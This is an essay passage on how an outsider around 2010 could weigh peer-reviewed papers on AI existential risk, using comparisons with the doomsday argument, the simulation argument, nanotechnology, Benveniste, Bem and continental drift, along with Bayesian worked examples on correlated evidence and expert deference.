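In the early 1980s the astrophysicist Brandon Carter noticed that people might reason about their own place in history as they would about a numbered ball drawn from an unknown urn. Suppose one urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10, another holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000, and you draw number 7 without knowing which urn it came from. If you thought the urns equally likely beforehand, you should now be about 99.999% sure it was the small one. In the case of history, roughly 60 billion people were born before us. That is an ordinary position if 200 billion people will ever live, but an extraordinarily early one if 200 trillion will. Our position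 is a thousand times as likely under the smaller total, so someone who had given that total a 5% chance and the larger one 95% should raise the 5% to 98%.

The doomsday argument reached the forums before Bostrom published on it in a philosophy journal. In *The Doomsday argument*, Bostrom (1997) told the Extropians list that the argument was "a potential refutation of the core of the transhumanist world-view", since transhumanists hoped for a very long future with very many people in it. So members of the list were at least willing to discuss an argument they had good reason to dislike.

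In 1998 *Mind*, one of the most selective journals in philosophy, published Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver's refutation of the doomsday argument. They imagined a species with 1,000 members in all, each guessing that the total will be at most twice their own birth rank. Of these guesses, 501 are right and 499 are wrong, hardly better than a coin toss. The next year *Mind* published Bostrom's reply, *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*. He pointed out that everyone in the example makes the riskiest guess they would accept at even odds. If they guess at most three times their rank instead, 667 are right, and if they guess at most thirty times, 967 are right.

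*Mind* published both a refutation of the doomsday argument and a reply to it, and nobody at the journal need have been careless. Bostrom's reply claimed that Korb and Oliver's five objections failed, not that the argument was sound. He thought there was still a serious problem in deciding which group we should regard ourselves as random members of. It might be all humans, all thinking beings, or only those able to follow the argument. If it is humans in the present biological sense, a small total might mean only that our descendants will turn into something else. Later, in *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom called the argument "inconclusive".

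*A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* admits that nearly everyone's first reaction is that something must be wrong with the argument, but people disagree about what. Bostrom wrote in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that he had met over a hundred objections, many of which contradicted one another. It also isn't clear which specialists an outsider should ask. According to *Apocalypse not just now* in the London Review of Books, the philosopher John Leslie found that cosmologists and philosophers of science were convinced more often than other academics, but Leslie was the argument's leading defender, so he wasn't a neutral source.

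The dispute continues more than forty years after Carter. Lampton (2020), in *Doomsday*, concluded that the argument has no predictive power, because we have records of our past but none of our future. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) reports no consensus on the right group. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, defend a mild shift towards smaller totals and think the choice of group matters less than people suppose. They also describe the statistician Radford Neal's rival method, which removes the shift.

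### The simulation argument

*Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) appeared in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in the same year that the paperclip maximiser appeared in a conference volume. Anyone who judged the two papers by venue would have taken the simulation argument more seriously.

Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: nearly all civilisations like ours die out before they can simulate their own ancestors in detail, nearly all that could do so choose not to, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. If some civilisations ran many such simulations, simulated people would vastly outnumber the rest. With 999 simulated histories for each original one, a person who could not tell them apart should put the chance of being in the original at only 0.1%. The argument assumes that a simulated person could be conscious, which some philosophers deny.

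A reader could accept all of this and still think that we are not in a simulation, because one of the other two possibilities may be true. Bostrom put the probability that we are in one at about 20%, and Chalmers put it at about 25% in 2022, according to *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, by the philosopher Harris. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thought it highly improbable. Popular accounts tend to leave out the first two possibilities and report that an Oxford philosopher thinks we live in a computer. An outsider who had only heard about the paper would therefore think the journal had approved a claim that Bostrom did not make in it.

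Harris defends the second possibility. A simulated civilisation may run simulations of its own, and each extra layer uses computing power that the machines at the bottom have to supply. If those machines run out of capacity, or their owners get worried and shut them down, everyone in the layers above disappears. A civilisation that isn't sure whether it is simulated therefore has a selfish reason not to start running simulations. The argument is ingenious, but a few reckless civilisations would be enough to produce a lot of simulated people.

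Others have tried to prove mathematically that we don't live in a simulation. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) answers one attempt by noting that nobody has found a physical process that an ordinary computer could not in principle reproduce. After more than twenty years, critics have not refuted Bostrom's argument, but they still don't believe that they live in a simulation.

### Drexler's molecular machines

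The case for molecular nanotechnology had many of the same supporters as the case for AI risk. K. Eric Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute, where Bostrom gave an early version of his 2002 paper. Minsky supervised Drexler's doctorate, and Kurzweil promoted both ideas. Drexler proposed "molecular assemblers". *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) describes them as devices that position atoms and molecules for precisely defined reactions. In principle, they could build a great many things, including more assemblers.

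Drexler published in respected journals. His first paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, and a reference list from the Foresight Institute includes later ones in the *Annual Review of Biophysics and Biomolecular Structure* and a journal of the Royal Society. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, he calculated in detail how tiny gears, bearings and arms would behave. The calculations suggested that such parts were consistent with known physics, but nobody knew how to build the first assembler.

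Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Smalley objected in 2001 that an assembler would need "magic fingers", because it would have to control many atoms at once in a space too small for the tools. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. According to the Foresight Institute, which sided with Drexler, Smalley then accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, could do precise chemistry. But Smalley argued that enzymes work in water and so could not make most of the hard materials Drexler had in mind. They exchanged letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003 without coming any closer to agreement.

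The New Atlantis (2004) said that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler in a dozen years. This was a sympathetic description of the debate, and weak evidence that assemblers would work, since nobody had built one. A committee of the US National Research Council took a more useful position in 2006, concluding that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would eventually achieve and recommending paying for experiments.

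Kurzweil (2003) predicted in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that by the 2020s molecular assembly would be helping to overcome poverty and disease. Chemists have made real progress since then. In 2013 a team in Manchester built a molecule that joins amino acids in a set order, a little like a ribosome, and three chemists shared the 2016 Nobel Prize for molecular machines. But Drexler's general-purpose assembler, the technology behind the top danger on Bostrom's 2002 list, is still a proposal 45 years after Drexler's first paper.

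### Water with a memory, and students who saw the future

Experimental claims can be discredited much faster. In June 1988 Jacques Benveniste, who worked at a French government laboratory, reported in *Nature* that an antibody still triggered a reaction in human white blood cells after being diluted until probably none was left. About two dozen tenfold dilutions would have removed the last molecule, and some of his samples had gone through the equivalent of 120. If he was right, water could retain the effect of a substance that was no longer in it, as homeopaths believe.

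Before publishing Benveniste's paper, *Nature* asked for other laboratories to repeat the work. Some did, but Science Frontiers (1988) noted that Benveniste had selected them. The editors then printed the paper alongside an editorial that called the results unbelievable. In *A Brief History Of Dubious Science*, Dixon counted two earlier papers that *Nature* had published with editorials questioning them. An outsider who knew only that *Nature* had published Benveniste's paper would not have known that its editors did not believe him.

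Within weeks, *Nature*'s editor, John Maddox, spent a week in Paris with Walter Stewart, who investigated scientific misconduct, and the magician James Randi. When the people counting the cells did not know which tubes had held the antibody, the effect disappeared. The visitors accused the laboratory of self-delusion but not of fraud, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nature of Science*. Many scientists disliked how *Nature* had handled the investigation, and The Scientist's *Criticism Builds Over Nature Investigation* compared the affair to a soap opera. In 1993, researchers in London repeated the experiment with proper blinding and found no effect.

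The other experimental case came slightly too late for an outsider in 2010. In 2011 Daryl Bem, a well-known psychologist at Cornell University, published nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, the leading journal in its field. In eight of the nine, Bem reported statistically significant signs that future events had influenced the participants. In the first experiment, students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose its position only afterward. When the picture was erotic, they were right 53.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

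The journal that published Bem's paper printed a critique in the same issue. The following year, one team reported three failed replications, which the journal had declined to consider because it did not publish straight replications. Another team found no effect in seven experiments with more than 3,000 people. In 2023, Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues published a much larger version of Bem's first experiment, which believers and sceptics had helped to design. Over 37,836 trials, people guessed correctly 49.89% of the time.

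Bem's case is in some ways more disturbing than Benveniste's, because Bem mostly followed the normal methods of his discipline and his referees applied its normal standards. Many psychologists concluded that if those methods could produce evidence that people can see the future, they had probably produced a lot of other false evidence too.

### The continents that did move

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, and to fossils and rock formations that stop at one side of an ocean and continue on the other. Most geologists rejected the idea, especially in the United States. They objected, correctly, that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move a continent.

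Two respected geologists helped to keep continental drift under discussion. Alexander du Toit, a South African, went to South America to compare its rocks with those at home, and the Carnegie Institution of Washington published his results in 1927. Arthur Holmes, a British pioneer of dating rocks by their radioactivity, offered a better mechanism in a paper published in Glasgow in 1931. He suggested that radioactive heat might drive slow currents in the rock beneath the crust, and that these could carry the continents along. Neither publication was refereed in the modern way, so the case fits the rule only loosely, and neither changed many minds at the time. An outsider in 1940 would have seen a few able people supporting the idea and a discipline that was mostly unconvinced, much as an outsider did with AI risk in 2010.

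The decisive evidence came from the sea floor. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews argued in *Nature* that if new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, its rocks should preserve past reversals of the Earth's magnetic field as matching stripes on both sides of the ridge. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, had the same idea that year, but *Nature* and another journal rejected his paper. In 1966 researchers found the matching stripes in ships' measurements, and within a few years most geologists had accepted continental drift, though Wegener, du Toit and Holmes had all died by then.

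### What separated the cases

| Claim | Standing in 2010 | Standing in 2026 | Decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument | Open | Open | None yet |
| We may be living in a simulation | Open | Open | None yet |
| Molecular assemblers | Open | Open, and behind its supporters' schedule | None yet |
| Water has a memory | False | False | Blind tests, 1988 and 1993 |
| People can sense the future | Bem's paper not yet out | False | Replications from 2012 |
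| Continents drift | True | True | Magnetic stripes, 1966 |

These disputes ended only when somebody had made a prediction that other people could check. Benveniste and Bem predicted results that any competent laboratory could look for, so their claims failed within a few years. Wegener's supporters had to wait until ships could measure the magnetism of the sea floor. The doomsday argument yields no prediction that anyone can check before humans die out.

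The checks also had to be independent. Of the laboratories that tested Benveniste's claim, only those he had chosen agreed with him. Arguments need similarly independent checks, and Chalmers's citation of Omohundro was about as weak a check as agreement from a laboratory Benveniste had chosen.

Support from specialists in the relevant field is harder to use as a guide. Du Toit and Holmes were geologists, and the main evidence for continental drift at the time was geological, so their support was worth more than a philosopher's would have been. Yet most other geologists were wrong about drift for about half a century. Specialists correctly doubted Benveniste and Bem, but decades of successful chemistry and physics supported those doubts. Geologists in 1930 had no comparable knowledge of what lay under the oceans, and AI researchers in 2009 had none of how a machine cleverer than themselves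 would behave.

The AI papers of 2002 to 2010 had most in common with the three open cases. They contained no repeatable experiment, and critics could question a premise but not show that it was false. But unlike the doomsday argument, the AI papers were about machines that engineers were trying to build, so researchers could eventually test claims about how such machines behave, though not claims about extinction.

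### Why this gives no base rate

The base rate here is the share of such claims that turn out to be true. By 2010 only two of the cases had been clearly resolved, with one claim proving true and the other false. Even if they had been a random sample, two cases would be too few to estimate the rate well. Someone who began by treating every possible rate as equally likely would, after seeing both, be 95% confident that the true rate was between 9% and 91%. Adding Bem's case would narrow the range only to about 7% to 81%.

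These cases are far from a random sample. People remember continental drift because the experts were embarrassed, and Benveniste because a magician came to inspect the laboratory. Hardly anyone remembers the strange papers that few people read and nobody followed up. Advocates of an unpopular idea will naturally mention Wegener, and its opponents will mention homeopathy.

Leaving out the open cases would make the comparison worse. False experimental claims are often settled quickly, while arguments about the distant future may stay open for decades. Counting only settled disputes would therefore mean comparing AI risk mainly with experimental claims, which it resembles least.

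A proper count would start with a rule for choosing papers and include every paper that met it in certain journals in, say, 1980. Somebody who did not know how the claims had turned out would decide which were startling, and somebody else would check how those claims stood thirty years later. Even if few of them proved true, the papers could still be useful evidence. If 100 startling claims are true and 1,000 are false, and respectable scholars publish in defence of 50 of the true ones and 100 of the false ones, then two-thirds of the claims with papers are false. But true claims are five times as likely as false ones to have papers, so finding a paper raises the chance that a claim is true from 9% to 33%. Working out the real ratio would also require counting the startling claims that no respectable scholar ever defended, and hardly anyone keeps a list of those.

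## Working out how far credence should have moved

Nobody has counted how often true and false claims attract respectable papers, so an outsider in 2010 could not look up a likelihood ratio for the four AI papers. The outsider could still guess plausible probabilities and see which guesses affected the result. The probabilities in the examples below are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

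### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a probability of 20% has odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives a simple rule for revising the odds after some new evidence E:

new odds = old odds × P(E | true) ÷ P(E | false)

P(E | true) is the probability of E if the claim is true. The rule multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, P(E | true) / P(E | false). Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives the new probability.

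For the office worker, seeing a colleague's umbrella had a likelihood ratio of three. If she started with a 20% chance of rain, her odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, and her probability rises to 43%. Then another colleague comes in with an umbrella. If he looked at the sky for himself and is just as good a guide, she multiplies her odds by three again and reaches 69%. But if he brings an umbrella whenever the first colleague does, his umbrella has a likelihood ratio of one, and she should stay at 43%.

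With several pieces of evidence, the rule is therefore:

new odds = old odds × [P(E₁ | true) ÷ P(E₁ | false)] × [P(E₂ | E₁, true) ÷ P(E₂ | E₁, false)] × …

Each later ratio is conditional on the evidence already counted. This follows from an axiom in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*: the probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Someone who multiplies ratios worked out separately assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent.

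### Four papers on one argument

Suppose an outsider starts by giving a startling claim a 2% chance of being true. Call an argument careful if it contains no mistake that a competent specialist would spot. A careful argument can still have a false premise, if nobody yet knows enough to tell that it is false. Suppose also that:

- if the claim is true, there is a careful argument for it with probability 0.9
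- if the claim is false, there is a careful argument for it with probability 0.5, because clever people can make a good case for many false things
- an author who submits a careful argument gets it into print with probability 0.5, and an author who submits a careless one does so with probability 0.1.

A paper can appear because the argument was careful or because a careless one slipped through, so:

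P(paper | true) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46

P(paper | false) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

The likelihood ratio for one paper is 0.46 ÷ 0.30, or about 1.5, which raises the outsider's credence from 2% to 3%. If four papers made unrelated arguments, the outsider could multiply the odds by this ratio four times, or by about 5.5 in total. The odds would then rise from 0.0204 to 0.113, and the probability to about 10%.

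Now suppose that all four papers defend the same argument. It is either careful in all of them or careless in all of them, which changes the sum:

P(four papers | true) = 0.9 × 0.5⁴ + 0.1 × 0.1⁴ = 0.05626

P(four papers | false) = 0.5 × 0.5⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 0.03130

The joint ratio is only about 1.8, and the outsider ends up at about 3.5%. Most of the increase comes from the first paper:

| Papers so far | Ratio for the latest paper, given the earlier ones | Joint ratio | Probability that the claim is true | Probability that the argument is careful |
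|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 2.0% | 51% |
| 1 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 3.0% | 84% |
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.74 | 3.4% | 96% |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.79 | 3.5% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 1.01 | 1.80 | 3.5% | 99.8% |

The papers make it nearly certain that the argument is careful, but they barely change the probability that its conclusion is true, because false claims also have careful arguments half the time. Even if the outsider became certain that the argument was careful, the likelihood ratio would be 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, and no number of further papers could raise it above that. An outsider can easily go from "serious people have checked this" to "this is probably true" without noticing that these are separate conclusions.

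### Changing the guesses

The ceiling depends mostly on the probability that a false claim has careful arguments for it. If that probability is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the ceiling is 9, and four papers raise the outsider's credence from 2% to about 15%.

The right figure depends on the subject. In mathematics, a careful argument is nearly decisive, because a false statement very rarely has a proof that specialists cannot fault. A false premise about machines that nobody has built can survive much longer, because nobody can test it. For predictions about such machines, 0.5 seems more realistic than 0.1, and it may be too low.

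The quality of the journals matters less than one might expect. If journals never published careless arguments, a single paper would bring the ratio to its ceiling of 1.8. If they published careless arguments with probability 0.4, four papers would have a joint ratio of only 1.3, and the outsider's credence would end up at 2.7%. So better venues than the ones Bostrom and Omohundro used would have made an outsider surer that the arguments were careful, but would have changed their credence in the conclusions much less.

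The final credence depends heavily on the starting point, so two people who agree completely on how strong the papers are as evidence can still disagree about AI risk. With the original guesses, four papers on one argument raise a credence of 10% to 17%, but a credence of 0.1% only to 0.18%.

Papers can also partly overlap. If two papers defend one argument and two defend another, unrelated one, the joint likelihood ratio is about 3, which raises a credence of 2% to 5.8%. Even that ratio is probably too high for most of the AI claims, because only a few of the papers argued for each claim.

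### Adding the sceptics

An outsider should count the AAAI panel's scepticism as well as the papers. Suppose a panel of leading AI researchers would express doubts about a startling AI claim with probability 0.9 if it were false and 0.6 if it were true, since experts can be slow to accept startling truths. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67, which lowers the outsider's credence from 3.5% to 2.4%. If the probability of doubting a true claim were only 0.45, the ratio would be 0.5 and the credence would fall to 1.8%, slightly below its starting point.

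The panel's ratio also has to be conditional on the papers. If the panelists only suspected that the argument was sloppy, their doubts should have little effect on someone who is more than 99% sure that it is careful. If they knew something about its premises, such as how slowly AI was advancing, their doubts count against the conclusion. The panel's remark about disappointing progress suggests that some of its doubts were about the premises.

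### Leaders and followers

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, their credentials, their interests and biases, their past records, and how many other experts agree with each.

Goldman thought that past records might be the best of these five, and explained how a novice could check them. A novice in 2000 could not work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right deserves trust on the next one. In 2010 nobody had a record of correctly predicting how superhuman machines behave, so an outsider had to rely more on the other four.

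Numbers of supporters can mislead. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more about a claim from the followers, even if there are thousands of them, because they would have agreed with him whether or not it was true. The followers do not have to be completely slavish for this to hold. If a follower agrees with the guru 80% of the time when he is right and 80% of the time when he is wrong, the follower's agreement still has a ratio of one. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A second opinion supports the claim only if:

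P(second person agrees | first believes it, true) > P(second person agrees | first believes it, false)

In the example with four papers on one argument, the two figures for the second paper are 0.49 and 0.43, so it counts only a little. Goldman described two ways a second person can meet the condition. They can reach the belief by a separate route, as a second eyewitness does, or they can listen to the first person's reasons, look for objections that the first person missed, and find answers to them.

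Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general, and offered a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his reasoning with an example about weather forecasters. People who cannot forecast the weather may still be good judges of forecasters, so if sensible people who know a forecaster's record all believe the forecast, their trust is a reason to believe it.

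Another philosopher, Jennifer Lackey, argued in 2013 that a belief based entirely on someone else's word can still add support, as long as the person who holds it has used some judgement. That means considering whether the source is reliable, watching for reasons to doubt it and comparing what it says with what they already know. Lackey agreed that somebody who repeats the source uncritically adds nothing.

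Barnett's *Belief Dependence* defends something close to Goldman's view by asking how predictable the agreement was. If an outsider could have known in advance that the second person would agree with the first, the second opinion adds nothing. Barnett's examples involve students in a logic exam, where Chad copies an answer from Beth. Suppose there are two possible answers that seemed equally likely beforehand, and Beth is right five times in six.

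| What Chad does | Probability that their shared answer is right |
|---|---|
| Copies Beth blindly | 83% |
| Checks Beth's answer, and would correct half of any mistakes | 91% |
| Works alone, and is as accurate as Beth | 96% |

Sometimes Chad copies Beth's answer without checking it, but only after deciding that she is good at logic. Barnett argued that the useful evidence in that case is Chad's good opinion of Beth, which would be just as useful if Chad were ill and missed the exam. This seems the right way to treat Coady's forecasters. An outsider should count their admirers' opinions once, as evidence about who is reliable.

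People's judgments can also be dependent when nobody has copied anybody. Barnett imagined millions of people who all tell male chicks from female ones by the same method, which is 90% reliable and which nobody misapplies. If they all judge a chick to be male, the probability that it is male is still 90%, because they would all make the same mistake on the same chick. Agreement among authors who have never met can similarly add little evidence if they all start from the same unexamined premise, such as that an advanced machine will pursue goals.

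Chalmers was not a blind follower of Omohundro and might have noticed a flaw in his paper, so his citation of it was some evidence that the argument was sound, as Lackey would say. But he wrote only a few sentences about the danger, which gave little sign of how hard he had looked for a flaw. Suppose he would have caught a serious flaw one time in ten, and would have cited the paper unless he caught one. His citation then has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, in favour of the argument being sound.

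### Readers who can judge the argument

Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) explains why someone who fully understands an argument learns little more from finding out who believes it. Its example is a sprinkler that runs only at night and makes the pavement slippery. Someone who knows it is night has more reason to expect a slippery pavement, because the sprinkler may be on. But someone who can see that the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about the pavement by checking the time. Similarly, true claims tend to have good arguments for them, and good arguments tend to persuade experts. Someone who can judge the argument directly no longer needs the experts' opinions as a sign of how good it is.

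A reader might start with a credence of 2% and work through the argument that the four papers share. If she is certain that the argument is careful, her credence should rise to 3.5%, and learning that four venues published it should not change her credence again. If she finds a definite mistake in the argument, her credence should fall to 0.4% and stay there no matter who published it.

Yudkowsky accepted that authority never becomes worthless. Good authorities are more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and decades of experience may help them judge a difficult step. Readers can also misjudge whether they have understood an argument. So most readers should still give publication a little weight, but less than if they had not read the papers.

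This raises the question of how far outsiders should trust their own judgement. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for a novice to try to settle a question directly, because experts' training gives them a significant edge. Experts have that edge on most questions in physics or medicine, but they have less of one on superintelligence, since no expert in 2010 had any experience of it and a patient reader could find the main gaps in the early AI risk papers.

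Some philosophers think an expert's word should replace people's own reasons, because if an expert is right more often than I am, mixing in my own opinion will lead me to make more mistakes. Lackey (2018) objected in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that this leaves people with no way to reject an authority who tells them something outrageous. If I regard my pastor as an authority on morals and he tells me that women are morally inferior to men, I would have to set aside everything I know to the contrary. Lackey proposed treating experts as advisers instead. This fits Bayes' rule, under which an expert's opinion changes a person's odds without erasing the evidence they already had. It also suits the AI case better, since an outsider who deferred entirely to Chalmers would have reached a different conclusion from one who deferred entirely to the AAAI panel.

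### Updating on each claim separately

The papers gave stronger evidence for some claims than for others, so a single ratio for "AI risk" would be misleading. The table gives some possible starting credences and ratios for an outsider. The figure for claim 2 assumes claim 1 is true, and the figure for claim 4 assumes claims 1 and 2 are true.

| Claim | Starting credence | Ratio for the papers | Ratio for the sceptics | Result |
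|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-level AI is likely within a century or so | 50% | 1.1 | 0.7 | 44% |
| 2. Superintelligence would soon follow | 30% | 1.5 | 0.8 | 34% |
| 3. Its goals need not be humane | 80% | 4 | 1 | 94% |
| 4. It would by default be dangerous | 20% | 1.8 | 0.9 | 29% |
| 6. The Singularity Institute's programme was a good response | 10% | 1 | 1 | 10% |

The outsider becomes slightly less confident in claim 1, because the papers mostly repeated other people's forecasts, while the panelists knew the state of the field at first hand. The papers give more support to claim 2, mainly through Chalmers, but his crucial premise was untested. The EA Forum post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that very high confidence in a fast take-off was unreasonable in the early and mid-2000s, because advocates had not yet dealt with many possible arguments for a slower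 one. A rise from 30% to 34% is consistent with that.

Claim 3 has the highest ratio because a false claim about what is possible would rarely have a careful argument to support it. Readers who had already checked Bostrom's example themselves should use a ratio close to one for its publication.

Nearly all the support the papers give claim 4 comes from Omohundro's, and a ratio of 1.8 may be too high given the conditions his argument needs. Claim 4 cannot be true unless claim 3 is, so its ratio already includes any support from claim 3. Credence in claim 6 should not change, since none of the papers assessed the Institute's programme.

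Claims 1, 2 and 4 all have to be true for the danger to arise in the way the papers described. Multiplying their starting credences gives 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 3%, and multiplying their updated credences gives about 4.3%. The probability of a catastrophe from this danger is lower, because people might recognise it and take precautions that work.

The table leaves out claim 5, that the chance of catastrophe is large enough to act on. This claim follows from the other probabilities, the stakes and the downsides of acting, so it does not need its own ratio.

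### Believing a claim and investigating it

Someone who thinks a claim is 3.5% likely does not believe it, but may have good reason to investigate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes disagreements about what to believe from disagreements about what to do. Two people can both think AI will probably be harmless and still disagree about whether to pay someone to study the danger.

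Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, used a related distinction between believing a claim, which is being disposed to feel that it is true, and accepting it, which is treating it as given for a particular purpose. A doctor giving a second opinion may set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and report only what the test results suggest, even if she thinks that diagnosis is probably right. Similarly, a researcher can take a dangerous superintelligence as given for a project and work out what would follow, without thinking that one is likely. So an outsider should be careful about inferring from a paper on AI risk that its author is convinced.

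Suppose a study of a possible danger costs 1 unit of money. If the danger is real, the study has a 1% chance of leading to a precaution that saves 4,000 units; otherwise it achieves nothing. The expected gain is the funder's credence that the danger is real × 0.01 × 4,000, or 40 times the credence. The study is therefore worth paying for if the credence is above 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%.

| Credence | Expected gain | Cost | Worth funding? |
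|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 | 1 | No |
| 3.5% | 1.4 | 1 | Yes |

In this case, four papers on a single argument are enough to change the funder's decision, although the funder still thinks the claim is almost certainly false. A funder who paid for a hundred unrelated studies of this kind would expect 96 or 97 of the dangers not to be real, but would still come out about 40 units ahead on average.

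If the stakes were a thousand times higher, the study would be worth funding at a credence of 2%, or even 0.01%, before anyone had published a paper. Human extinction would be a loss at least that large, so the papers may have made little difference to whether an investigation was worthwhile. They were more useful for deciding what to investigate. Before reading them, an outsider might reasonably have expected a specialist to find an obvious blunder in the argument within a week. Once it seemed clear there was none, it made more sense to study the premises by asking, for example, whether each gain in intelligence leads to another and how often builders would get a machine's goals right.

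This reasoning can easily justify too much, because anyone can invent a story with enormous stakes and demand that people look into it. One check is that money and attention are limited, so a funder has to compare AI with engineered diseases, nuclear war and every other danger on Bostrom's list. Another is the chance that a study leads to a precaution that works, which was 1% in the example. For a prophecy with no premises that anyone can examine, that chance is close to zero, so even high stakes don't justify a study. The AI papers at least had premises that people could examine, though in 2010 nobody knew how likely research on AI risk was to make anyone safer.

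The more time or money an action takes, the higher the credence an outsider also needs to justify it. Almost anyone curious about the subject could reasonably have spent a few days reading the papers, and even a small probability that the danger was real would have justified paying a few academics to look for mistakes in them. A large donation to the Singularity Institute also required some confidence in claim 6, and the papers gave no reason to be more confident of that.

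## How outsiders of the time weighed the academic support

Three people who faced this kind of decision around 2010 recorded their reasoning in detail. Alexander Kruel, who would soon start emailing experts about AI risk, was giving money to the Singularity Institute and wondering whether he should. Holden Karnofsky had to decide whether GiveWell should recommend the Institute to other donors. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had co-founded Skype and sold his shares, was looking for something to do next.

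### A donor who could not judge the argument

In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, Kruel (2010) told other LessWrong members that he could follow much of the site's reasoning but could not tell how far to trust it. The estimates seemed to support only one another, and he called the result a castle in the air. "There is no peer review," he wrote, yet people were donating considerable amounts of money.

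This was too strong as a statement about AI risk in general, since referees had reviewed Bostrom's 2002 paper. But Kruel mainly wanted to know whether the Institute deserved support. Bostrom's paper would not have settled that, and nobody had published an independent assessment of the Institute's programme.

Kruel also asked why better-known thinkers were not alarmed. If the danger was so great, he thought, Vinge, Hanson and Kurzweil should be using all their influence to warn people, or giving everything they had to the Institute. He wondered why Drexler and Minsky did not at least signal their support. This was a better question than why academics in general were silent, because most of these people knew the ideas well. Their inaction is still hard to interpret. Someone who gives the Institute nothing may think that AI is harmless, that it is a long way off, or that the danger is real but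 the Institute cannot help. Hanson took the subject seriously but disagreed with Yudkowsky about how fast AI would advance.

The post drew more than 600 comments. One of the better ones addressed Kruel's demand for empirical evidence. The commenter pointed out, as Bostrom had in 2002, that nobody can safely learn about such a danger by experiment, so people have to reason from what they already know, including physics. That is correct, but it does not help anyone who cannot tell whether the reasoning is good.

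Yudkowsky told Kruel to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and give everything to the charity that did the most good per dollar, instead of spreading his donations to be safe. This is standard economic advice for a small donor. But Kruel had no probabilities he trusted, and he asked to see the formulas and variables that the Institute's staff used. Another donor, who wrote as Rain, thought the Institute would very probably fail but supported it because hardly anyone else was working on the problem. Rain hoped that papers then in preparation would bring peer review from respected venues.

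Several people told Kruel to read more of the site. He replied that he had tried sending academics there, but they had skimmed it and complained about the lack of references. The early papers could have helped him, since a professor who would not read hundreds of blog posts might have read ten pages by Omohundro.

Two months later an informed critic did respond in public. In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) criticised the Institute's view that a superhuman AI would probably have values too unlike ours to keep people around. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument for this view, so he constructed one himself. He thought the argument made sense if you accepted its premises, which he did not. Goertzel was trying to build general AI and so had a stake in the answer, but he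 also knew the Institute from the inside. Kruel, who had wanted a third-party examination, pointed other LessWrong members to the post.

### GiveWell's two judgements

Karnofsky is easy to misread as someone who dismissed AI risk and later came round. In fact he held one opinion about the danger and another about the Institute, and they changed at different times:

| Year | The danger | The Institute |
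|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Enormous, and deserves serious discussion | Not a strong opportunity for donors |
| 2011 | Unfriendly AI is an existential risk | Not convinced that it has the right team or approach |
| 2012 | Launching an all-powerful AI agent would very probably end in disaster | Not recommended; its work might even add to the danger |
| 2016 | A real risk, and an outstanding cause for donors | Better run, with staff who have thought about the problem as much as anyone |

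In the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky explained why he would not choose where to donate solely by the size of the danger. Some supporters argued that preventing extinction was so valuable that even a minute chance of success justified a donation. He compared this to "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger with no evidence promises an astronomical benefit in return for your money. Karnofsky said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but he could not confidently put the Institute's chance of success above any threshold, however low.

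Nick Beckstead, who later worked for him, answered that people can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it exceeds some minimum. Beckstead did not know how likely the copper market was to do very well in thirty years, but thought the odds were at least one in a thousand. This is a good point in general, but it is easier to apply to copper, which has a long price history, than to a small non-profit trying something nobody had done before.

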